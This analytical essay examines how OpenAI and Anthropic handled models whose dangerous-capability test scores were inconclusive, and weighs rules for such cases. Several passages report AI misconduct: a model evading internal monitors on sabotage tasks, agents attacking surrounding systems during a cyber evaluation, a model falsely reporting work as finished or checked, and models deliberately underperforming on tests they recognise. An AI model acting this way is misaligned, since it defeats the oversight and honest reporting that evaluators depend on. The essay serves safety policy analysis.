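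However, Opus 4 went through the same tests, and Anthropic doesn't describe adding any for Sonnet 4 because of its middle-zone scores. The uplift trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further analysis and testing but did not expect the results to change its decision, and it released the model in the meantime.

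Anthropic therefore followed its rule only if evaluations it was already running count as additional. The rule is vague enough to permit this, since it doesn't specify which evaluation a model in the middle zone needs, whether the evaluation has to finish before release, or which safeguards apply until then. Even so, the two virology scores are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, in its report on activating ASL-3, that Sonnet 4 "did not approach" the thresholds of concern. The scores put the model well inside the zone Anthropic had set aside for uncertain cases.

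The best argument for the decision is that the uplift trial is closer to real misuse than the virology tasks, and Sonnet 4's result was far enough below 2.8× to allow for chance. Anthropic could still have missed a danger, because part of its case rested on Sonnet 4's similarity to a model it had already cleared. Jackson and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons, and Anthropic gave little weight to one in its creative biology test.

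### Epoch AI's assessment

Ho and Berg examined eight AI companies' biology evaluations in June 2025, shortly after the models' release. They concluded that existing evaluations were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are compatible if the developer must show that a model is safe, because the evidence of safety can be even weaker than the evidence of danger.

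Ho and Berg's main point about question-and-answer tests is that low scores can help rule out a capability but high scores can't establish it, which is also OpenAI's view of some of its own tests. Models had also improved quickly, and by 2025 they scored close to perfect on most public biology tests. Ho and Berg gave more weight to the virology questions with images, which are difficult and test practical know-how. They thought Anthropic was wrong to call that test saturated, because the best score by any model was then 43.8%. The disagreement may be partly about what "saturated" means, since the test could still show which models were better but could no longer clear any of them.

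Ho and Berg's second criticism was secrecy. Anthropic didn't explain where 2.8× and 5× came from or publish the scheme for grading the plans. Some secrecy may be necessary to avoid helping attackers, but publishing the highest possible score, for instance, would be unlikely to help them. Without such details, outsiders mostly have to trust the company, which has an incentive to test too little. Ho and Berg therefore suggested relying more on outside evaluators. Anthropic did share its complete assessment with some outside testing partners, but not with the public. It was also more open than its competitors. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no clear cutoffs for individual evaluations, so outsiders had even less to check their decisions against.

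The third criticism concerned the physical work of making a weapon. Sceptics argue that amateurs lack hands-on laboratory skills and access to equipment, and written tests barely address either. Ho and Berg thought this objection was reasonable but possibly overstated, and that only laboratory trials could settle much of it. Even laboratory trials could understate a model's help, because they could end before a determined attacker would give up.

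Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) answers some of these points without mentioning Epoch AI. Anthropic agreed that written trials are imperfect proxies but argued that they show it is plausible for a model to help a non-expert more than the internet does. It also described a small 2024 laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a sign that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people think.

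This is weak evidence on either question. Eight participants are enough to reveal only a very large effect, and a control group that already does well leaves little room for improvement. Since the procedures were basic, the result also shows little about harder work. Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger study. The essay doesn't explain the 2.8× and 5× cutoffs.

### The cutoffs in later system cards

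Anthropic kept the 50% and 80% cutoffs for the virology tasks through at least February 2026, although all four later models in the table below scored near or above 80%. It released those models under ASL-3.

| Model | Released | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.845 | 0.912 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
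| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was above the rule-in threshold on both tasks. Yet Anthropic said in the model's *System Card* (2025) that it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold, and it again called ASL-3 a precaution. It ran no uplift trial or expert probing this time, and relied on automated tests and a comparison with Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. This comparison was safer than the one between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 because Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 already had the stricter safeguards. If the comparison was misleading, the likely result was an unnecessary precaution.

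Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 adds an explanation of the thresholds that the Opus 4 card lacked. A score above a rule-out threshold means only that the test can no longer rule the capability out. A score above a rule-in threshold isn't decisive either, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide based on all the evidence. This is sensible for a single imperfect test, but it means that crossing the rule-in threshold has no definite consequence, so a model at 85% and one at 70% could both get ASL-3 as a precaution.

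Anthropic described a Claude Opus 4.6 score of 0.79 as "at" the 0.8 threshold, though strictly it was in the middle zone. The difference mattered little because the company was applying ASL-3 anyway and had dropped some tests that no longer helped to rule capabilities in or out. It now ran the older ASL-3 tests mostly to compare models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was above the rule-in thresholds on all three remaining ASL-3 biology tests.

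The harder decisions were now about ASL-4. Anthropic had said in advance that, in a trial with PhD-level experts, an uplift above 2× or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 would be an important warning sign. Opus 4.5 came close, with an uplift of 1.97× and an average of 5.8 failures. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic consulted experts and lowered the failure threshold to 1.8, saying this better reflected how hard it is to turn a written plan into practical work. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so it would not have fallen below the old threshold either, but the revision made the warning criterion much harder to meet just after a model had come close to it.

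The blogger thezvi agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* that ASL-3 was right for that model, but thought Anthropic's system for deciding had broken down because formal tests were no longer very informative and the company was relying on overall impressions. He thought other developers' systems were worse.

By July 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, though not novel ones, and kept the ASL-3 protections.

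## Later models that developers could not clearly classify

After Claude Opus 4, OpenAI and Anthropic released several more models that they could not confidently place above or below a capability threshold for biology, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Better evidence settled the question in only one case.

### OpenAI's biology classifications

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code on a user's behalf, in July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed biology results. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the model did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert. On multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge, it outscored at least four-fifths of PhD-level experts but fell short of the 80% that would be earned by choosing the experts' most common answer to each question. On virology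 questions with images, it did no better than earlier models.

The nonprofit SecureBio gave the model ten questions that required a thorough literature search. The model answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI also had seven biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version trained not to refuse. They found that it was roughly as good as a specialist at answering questions but less reliable at multi-step tasks. Some of its mistakes could have made a semi-experienced attacker lose months of work.

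OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of that level, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to it. Jackson and colleagues had the same worry about judging each new model only against existing ones.

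At launch, OpenAI turned on the High safeguards it had outlined in June 2025, when its models were approaching that level. The final decision belonged to the company's leadership. Three weeks after ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) announced the same precaution for the reasoning version of GPT-5, in almost the same words.

The doubt remained nearly 14 months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests relevant to the High level, each with an indicative threshold based on expert performance. Because Astra refuses some biology questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper bound on its score by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

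| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scored above three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI kept the High classification as a precaution and said that further laboratory uplift studies might change its conclusion. It was also considering retiring the last two tests, because models may be getting too good for them to be informative. Astra would then be above the threshold on one of the remaining tests and below it on the other.

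The hands-on knowledge result depends heavily on the refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16, so its true score could be anywhere from 63% to 90%, a range that includes the threshold. If it had done as well on the refused questions as on the 44 it answered, it would have scored about 86%. OpenAI's upper bound is a sensible way to avoid missing a danger, but it can't show that Astra would give a novice meaningful help.

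### Astra and the Critical cyber level

Tests of Astra in early August 2026 showed large gains in coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from these preliminary results and from experts' assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI announced this the next day, while Astra was still unreleased. It had classified no earlier model above High.

OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. Automated monitors began scanning Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including during training and testing, and could alert staff to interrupt it. OpenAI also began requiring an alignment test before internal use, and a period of restricted use before employees could widely use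 Astra as a coding agent.

Doubt about Astra's classification explains only part of the delay that summer. OpenAI also stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to secure its training systems after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation. Astra played no part in the incident. OpenAI then continued smaller runs under stricter controls but kept larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold. It restarted one large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

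The monitoring was a weaker interim safeguard than it may have seemed in August. Later tests showed that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. But Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. In a simulated version of the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

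OpenAI's leadership again had the final decision under the framework, and on 1 September, after 26 days of doubt, the company declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was not conclusive, because it had probably seen some of the flaws before. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

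OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra attack real software. They supervised the tests for safety and checked the results, but couldn't give Astra any ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a browser, but that version turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

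An outside test was less conclusive. The security lab Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A model can reach the Critical level by developing attacks on "many" hardened real-world systems, among other ways, but the definition gives no number. OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system, so it still had to judge whether these counted as "many", though it had much better evidence than on 7 August.

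The other way to reach the Critical level is to plan and carry out a whole attack on a hardened target, given a general goal. OpenAI reports more relevant results for this from Irregular, which tested the models on CyScenarioBench's ten long attack tasks. Astra solved nine of them at least once, compared with six for Sol. Its average success rate was 59%, 32 percentage points higher than Sol's. Irregular also estimated that, across all its tests, each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. It ran the tests in sandboxes without internet access, so Astra did not attack any live system.

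### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold applied to models that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's automated tests used much shorter tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had just reached the scores above which those tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. None of 18 employees who used the model heavily thought it could do the whole job. Anthropic expected it to have trouble using judgement, working with colleagues and staying coherent over several weeks.

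Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the cutoffs in February 2026. None of the 16 employees in a new survey thought it could replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tools. But some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful supporting software, so their unanimous answer depended partly on which tools they expected soon. In one automated test, experimental software more than doubled the model's performance.

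METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic rested its judgement mainly on those 16 answers, because most of its tests had become too easy for the models. As heavy users, the respondents were well placed to notice what the model couldn't do, but they all worked for the company that wanted to release it, and their shared habits could have led them all to miss the same abilities. Under time pressure, Anthropic also relied on Opus 4.6 to fix problems in the software used to evaluate it. The company didn't think this posed a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but recognised that a misaligned model could interfere with its own assessment this way.

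Anthropic said that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" for both models and called such assessments "difficult and subjective". But it judged that neither model had crossed the threshold. One internal team wrote up the evidence on AI research, another criticised the write-up, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision.

A model above the AI R&D-4 threshold needed ASL-3 security, which both models already had, and a written argument that the risk from misaligned goals was acceptable. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran a preliminary alignment audit instead of writing a full argument, and said it could make a case at least as strong as the one in its earlier sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4. It promised sabotage risk reports for all future models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, so that it could comply with its policy without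 having to decide borderline cases.

Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 shortly after launch and put the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) drew on evidence that Anthropic had not made public, so at least one outside group could check more than the published claims. A sabotage report can still be useful if the capability judgement is wrong, because it also considers whether a capable model would act harmfully and whether anyone would catch it.

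Anthropic never resolved the original doubt. About three months after releasing Opus 4.5, it replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold in a new version of its policy. One of the replacement thresholds covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and Anthropic believes several of its past models meet that definition. The new threshold is probably more useful, because a developer can start preparing an argument before a model can replace a researcher.

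The other replacement threshold covers AI that could automate research or dramatically speed it up. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below this threshold, partly because, in a sample of 886 everyday uses by its staff, the model stated a guess as fact in 41 and reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't in 16. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its research due to AI, and METR's testing supported its conclusion. In July Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 below the threshold too.

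### Mythos 5, Fable 5 and novel weapons

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions, for vetted partners. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, and thought it was a borderline case.

The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise in crop protection. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

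This is suggestive, but no teams worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been. The exercise was also so small that, if the two kinds of team were equally good, general biologists would take both top places by chance one time in five.

Other results suggested that the model was very capable. It outperformed Anthropic's earlier models at predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus would assemble correctly, even when testers gave it misleading data. Several expert red-teamers said it did work they would otherwise have given to a specialist consultant.

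But the model rarely came up with anything experts considered new, and it sometimes went ahead with plans after noticing flaws in them. In a trial with five teams of three people planning catastrophic attacks, every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic also gave less weight to the high scores because models tend to do worse in real work than in tests, and because getting their best performance takes expertise in both science and language models. The need for expertise is less reassuring for this threshold than for others, since a well-resourced weapons team could hire people with both kinds.

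Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also thought the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a novel weapon and make that work more likely to succeed. Anthropic's subject experts documented the evidence and colleagues commented on it before the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

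In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that a recent revision had made the threshold strictly harder to cross, because a model now had to be able to replace scarce experts. He thinks a state could have a chance of making a novel weapon with less exceptional scientists, and that obstacles other than expertise also matter. If he is right, a model could greatly increase the danger while staying below the threshold. Anthropic's own findings about Mythos 5 suggest this is a real possibility.

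Anthropic added protections despite its conclusion. New classifiers sent Fable 5 users' questions about advanced biology to an older Claude model, and vetted researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5 at first so that it could launch the model sooner, and planned to make the filters more precise afterwards. In the meantime, many biologists with legitimate questions had to use a weaker model.

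The extra protections covered theft less well. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security, but thought that a highly sophisticated state making a determined effort could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing its weights. It didn't believe that such states were prioritising this, but the classifiers don't protect against someone with a stolen copy, and well-resourced states are among the groups most able to use the model to develop a novel weapon.

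Anthropic judged the next version, Mythos 5.1, to be below the threshold "with some uncertainty" and gave Fable 5.1 the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, the judgement about Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on evaluations with human participants. Such evaluations are usually small, so the next one may also be inconclusive.

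### Comparing the cases

| Case | Evidence | Developer's position | Interim measures | Decision-maker | How the doubt ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, biology | Mixed tests, small gains over earlier models | No definitive evidence, treated as High | High safeguards from launch | OpenAI's leadership | Still open for Astra almost 14 months later |
| Astra, cyberattacks | Large gains, then successful attacks on real software | Could not rule out Critical, then declared it | Pauses, stricter security and monitoring | OpenAI's leadership | New tests settled it in 26 days |
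| Opus 4.5, AI research | Just reached the rule-out cutoffs, 18 employees said no | Below, but increasingly hard to rule out | ASL-3 security and a preliminary alignment audit | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic replaced the threshold after about three months |
| Opus 4.6, AI research | Above most cutoffs, 16 employees said no | Below, but difficult and subjective | ASL-3 security and a sabotage risk report | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic replaced the threshold the same month |
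| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, novel weapons | Rivalled specialists on some tasks, weak at new ideas | Below, but near the border | Broad biology filters and vetted access | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Still uncertain for the next version |

### Do developers classify upward when safeguards are ready?

One possible explanation for these decisions is that developers treat a model they are unsure about as dangerous when safeguards are ready and affordable, and otherwise rely on their judgement that it is below the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 biology decisions fit this explanation well. So does Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, because the company had decided to use its new safeguards before it had the test results.

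OpenAI's handling of Astra's biology results is also roughly consistent with it. At the High level, where safeguards had been running for more than a year, OpenAI kept the precaution despite mixed evidence. At the Critical level, which requires safeguards even during development, it cleared Astra because the model missed the thresholds on all four of its current tests. OpenAI said that three of those thresholds were difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. But most of the results weren't close to the thresholds. On one test, Astra scored 0.45 and the threshold was 0.75. Weak evidence of danger could therefore explain the decision to clear Astra just as well as the burden of safeguards could.

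Astra's cyber classification counts against the explanation. In early August the safeguards were neither ready nor cheap, yet OpenAI announced publicly that the model might be Critical and paused work on it. The recent security incident may have made the company unusually cautious, and doing nothing would have been hard to defend. However, OpenAI did not formally declare Astra Critical until it considered the safeguards sufficient for release. Readiness could therefore still affect when a company makes a formal finding, which would be a weaker version of the explanation. But OpenAI was also collecting evidence over the same weeks, which could account for the timing instead.

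Claude Opus 4.5 is an exception in the other direction. Anthropic relied on its judgement that the model was below AI R&D-4, although treating it as above would apparently have required little more than writing a report. The model already had the required security, and Anthropic strongly believed it could make the required argument about misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4 is another exception. Anthropic released it without the ASL-3 safeguards, even though it was running them for Opus 4 that day. However, applying them to a second popular model would have added to the costs and blocked more legitimate requests.

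The explanation fits part of the Mythos 5 decision. Anthropic could quickly filter biology requests, and it did. It lacked adequate protection against theft by a determined state, and it judged the model to be below the threshold. But blocking nearly all biology questions burdened users, and Anthropic did it though no finding required it. This suggests that a developer's willingness to add safeguards can be largely independent of its willingness to say that a model has crossed a threshold.

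These cases can't show which factor mattered most. OpenAI made both upward classifications in the table, and Anthropic made every judgement that a model was below the threshold. The two companies' policies or habits, rather than the burden of safeguards, could therefore explain the pattern. The evidence also differed in strength. The companies chose which doubts to publish, so a developer that cleared a borderline model without disclosing its doubts would not appear in the comparison.

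Anthropic has also made its classifications matter less. When it believes its safeguards keep the risk low, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves effort on a question that might have no clear answer, and it worked fairly well for Opus 4.6, because the company still wrote the report that a model above the threshold would have needed. It works less well for Mythos 5, because the filters address misuse by customers but not theft by a state, and the risk from theft depends heavily on whether the model can replace the rare experts.

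## What to do with a model inside the band

When evaluation results were inconclusive, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided how to treat the model after seeing them. A framework could instead set a rule in advance, under which the developer would assume the worst, hold the model back, release it in stages, pass the decision to someone else, or proceed as if the model were safe. All of these rules apply to a result between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds, but they differ in who bears the consequences of the uncertainty.

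### Treat the threshold as crossed

Under precautionary classification, the developer adds every safeguard that a model above the threshold would need, and removes them only if later evidence rules out the dangerous capability. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4.

Under this rule, the rule-in threshold no longer affects the safeguards, because the developer is in effect using one cutoff, at the lower edge of the band. On Heron's fifty-problem test, where scores from 27 to 33 are undecided, the developer would respond to a 27 the same way as to a 45. A model with a true success rate of 70% still has less than a 1% chance of not getting the safeguards. But a model at 50%, which doesn't worry the biologists, now has a 34% chance of getting them.

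Requiring safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability is reasonable if the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm they prevent. The rule works badly when the safeguards don't exist. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies, points out that Anthropic's 2025 policy called for ASL-4 safeguards at its higher weapons threshold but had not yet defined them. Anthropic has since cited a RAND report that calls the strictest security standard for model weights "currently not possible". A developer that can't rule out a capability at that level has to stop or find a reason to say that the model is below the threshold, and it will be tempted to do the latter.

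A developer that acts as a precaution also has trouble convincing others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to urge governments and competitors to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made the case weak. Precautionary safeguards tend to stay in place, and no developer in the cases above lifted them because a later test had cleared the model.

### Hold the release and test more

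The developer can instead keep the model in-house until stronger tests move the result out of the band. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers severe risks, comes close to requiring this. Developers who sign it promise to proceed only if they have determined that the risk is acceptable. If the result is undecided, they have not determined this, so on a strict reading they must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. However, the developer decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, and nothing limits how many times it can reassess the model.

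A hold needs exceptions for the tests whose results could end it. When OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra, it prioritised moving safety and alignment work into its new secure environments and planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. A complete stop would have prevented OpenAI from finding out what Astra could do. The framework also has to state what the hold covers, since a ban on public release doesn't stop the company's own staff from using the model or protect its weights from theft.

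Astra left the band in 26 days because experts could test it on real software, where it did very well. A model close to the threshold might stay in the band however long the developer tests it, and no developer can run the decisive test for a biological weapon. Without an end date, the hold could become a permanent ban on that model, but more probably the company would abandon the rule once a competitor released a similar one.

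### Release in stages under interim safeguards

A developer can release a model inside the band in stages, first to a small group of vetted users, with filters and monitoring, and then more widely as evidence comes in. The European Commission lists this among its examples of safety measures, along with initially withholding the model's weights from public download. Google may skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible body accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI also staged access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, but only after classifying the model as Critical.

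Releasing a model in stages lets the developer learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model. But a first month without incidents is weak evidence of safety. If 1,000 vetted users cause no incidents, the true rate among people like them could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million users would cause 3,000 incidents, and a public release would also reach people the vetting excluded. The developer should therefore widen access only when test results support it. Staging doesn't work for a model with published weights, because the developer can't withdraw them.

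### Refer the decision

A framework can send undecided results to a named person, a committee or an outside reviewer, whose decision takes the model out of the band. OpenAI and Anthropic already name who decides on all results, including undecided ones. Naming a decision-maker makes someone accountable but doesn't provide criteria for the decision.

Independent oversight helps somewhat. Under the European Code, the executive who monitors severe risks must not also run research or product development. Outside review can help too, if it comes in time. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and trustees. Anthropic sends it to formal outside reviewers within a week of that and asks for public comments within 30 days. These reviewers can criticise the decision but usually see it too late to change it. Anthropic says it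 will try to move the review earlier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that framework, asks Google for firmer commitments about when it will seek outside input.

If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with the risk from other companies' models, its board and trustees must also approve the report. Anthropic could require the same approval when its case depends on an inconclusive test.

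### Treat the threshold as uncrossed

Under this rule, the developer adds no safeguards until the model reaches the rule-in threshold. Google's handling of Gemini 3.1 Pro was a mild version of this. The model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google kept its existing protections in place, according to the model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company documents.

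Applying safeguards only above the band makes its upper edge the single cutoff. On Heron's test, a model at 50% has less than a 1% chance of getting unnecessary safeguards, but a model at 70% goes without safeguards 32% of the time. This can be the right choice when the possible harm is moderate and the safeguards would burden many users. For a catastrophic risk, it mainly protects the developer's release schedule.

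The rule also rewards poor testing. The table gives the highest score at which a model avoids safeguards, using the earlier capability threshold of 65% and a 5% error limit on each side.

| Number of tasks | If undecided counts as crossed | If undecided counts as uncrossed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
| 50 | 26 (52%) | 38 (76%) |
| 200 | 118 (59%) | 141 (70.5%) |

If a developer treats undecided models as safe, it can clear more capable models by running fewer tasks. Treating them as dangerous gives it a reason to run more tasks, because it can clear a model that scores 55% only with a precise test.

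### Deadlines and defaults

Suppose Heron's developer releases a model every three months and settles doubtful cases with a laboratory trial that takes six months. It launches Heron in January and starts the trial the same day. When the result arrives in July, the developer has already released a second model, Ibis, and is launching a third, Kestrel, so the result is for a model two releases old. Starting a new trial at every launch doesn't solve this, because the developer would still have no result for the model it was launching. Anthropic ran into the same problem with its real laboratory trial.

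A late result is still useful if it shows that Heron is dangerous, because its more capable successors probably are too. In that case, by July the public would have had six months of unprotected use of Heron and three of Ibis. But if Heron proves harmless, the developer has learned little about later models such as Kestrel.

A rule for models inside the band therefore needs a deadline and a default that takes effect if the deadline passes without an answer. In this case, the deadline should fall before April, when Ibis replaces Heron as the model that matters most.

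OpenAI already combines the two on a much shorter timescale. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), guidance from the American drug regulator, describes a similar arrangement. When a test suggests that an approved drug already on sale doesn't meet its specifications, the manufacturer must report this within three working days unless it shows by then that the result was invalid.

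A developer benefits from slow testing if it can release a model without safeguards while the results are inconclusive. Requiring safeguards until the results are clear gives it a reason to find faster tests and make its filters less disruptive. The better default is therefore to treat the threshold as crossed where adequate safeguards exist, and to hold the release where they don't. Either default could restrict a harmless model for a long time, so the developer also needs a way to lift the restriction when good evidence arrives late.

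### Conflicting tests and repeated tests

A developer usually has several tests, so the framework has to state how to combine their results. Suppose there are three tests with independent errors, each with a 5% chance of clearing a dangerous model and a 5% chance of flagging a safe one.

| Rule for three tests | Chance of clearing a dangerous model | Chance of flagging a safe model |
|---|---|---|
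| Clear the model if any test clears it | 14% | 0.01% |
| Follow the majority | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Clear the model only if every test clears it | 0.01% | 14% |

Real tests often share a proxy gap, which makes the majority rule less reliable than the table suggests. If the three tests always agreed, every rule in the table would have a 5% error rate in both directions. Results from three sets of written questions shouldn't override the result of one laboratory exercise.

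It also matters whether the tests measure the same ability or different steps of an attack. If they measure different steps, a low score on a necessary step can clear a model despite high scores elsewhere, provided that attackers have no other way to get past that step. For example, if a novice needs help with both planning and troubleshooting, a high troubleshooting score doesn't make a model dangerous when it is reliably useless at planning. The developer should decide which steps are necessary before seeing the scores. Otherwise, it could easily justify clearing the model by calling its weakest step essential.

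Averaging can hide disagreement between test results. In an FDA example, a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the labelled dose. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which passes, although the later results tend to confirm the initial failure. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average but suggest that the measurements are unreliable. FDA wants whoever decides on the batch to see every result.

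A developer that repeats a test until the model passes is using the first rule in the table. With three independent tries at a 5% error rate, the chance of clearing a dangerous model is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

If a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time, the model has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries. To keep the overall rate at 5% with three tries, each one would need an error rate of about 1.7%. The final pass alone also leaves out the evidence from earlier failures. If the test wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, two failures followed by a pass are 19 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, because the pass cancels only one of the failures.

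FDA inspectors found drug companies doing this and called it "testing into compliance". Under FDA guidance, a company should decide in advance the maximum number of retests and the point at which testing ends. If the results are still unsatisfactory, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. It can discard a failed result only if it has found and documented the error that caused it.

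Retesting can still be legitimate. In another of the FDA's examples, a batch first tests at 89.5%, then seven times between 98.8% and 99.1%, and a full investigation finds nothing wrong with the laboratory or the production line. The company's quality unit might then release the batch.

Trying one prompting method after another to find an AI model's highest score raises the rate of false alarms but makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger. Repeatedly testing a model to get a low score is objectionable.

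### Low scores from a model that recognises the test

A model can't easily fake an ability it lacks, but it can fail at something it is able to do, so low scores are less trustworthy than high ones. Recent research gives some reason to worry that models may underperform on tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would tell which was which between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions.

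Recognising a test doesn't always change how a model acts. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, found that one model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. But awareness had no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one case the model suspected that the test called for a refusal but went ahead anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

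Even a modest chance that a model deliberately underperforms makes a low score weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a test gives low scores to 95% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones, and that Heron initially has a 30% chance of being dangerous. A low score reduces this to 2.2%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would deliberately score low. A dangerous model would then get a low score 14.5% of the time, and the chance that Heron is dangerous after a low score would be 6.1%. With the costs assumed earlier, safeguards are worthwhile above 5%, so the developer should no longer release Heron without them.

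More questions of the same kind can't remove this doubt. Even an endless test would clear the dangerous model 10% of the time, so a low score could never be more than ten times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. The developer has to make underperformance less likely, for example by further training the model to do its best or by making the test harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Until then, it should lower the rule-out threshold or stop clearing models on that test alone.

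### Intermediate warning levels

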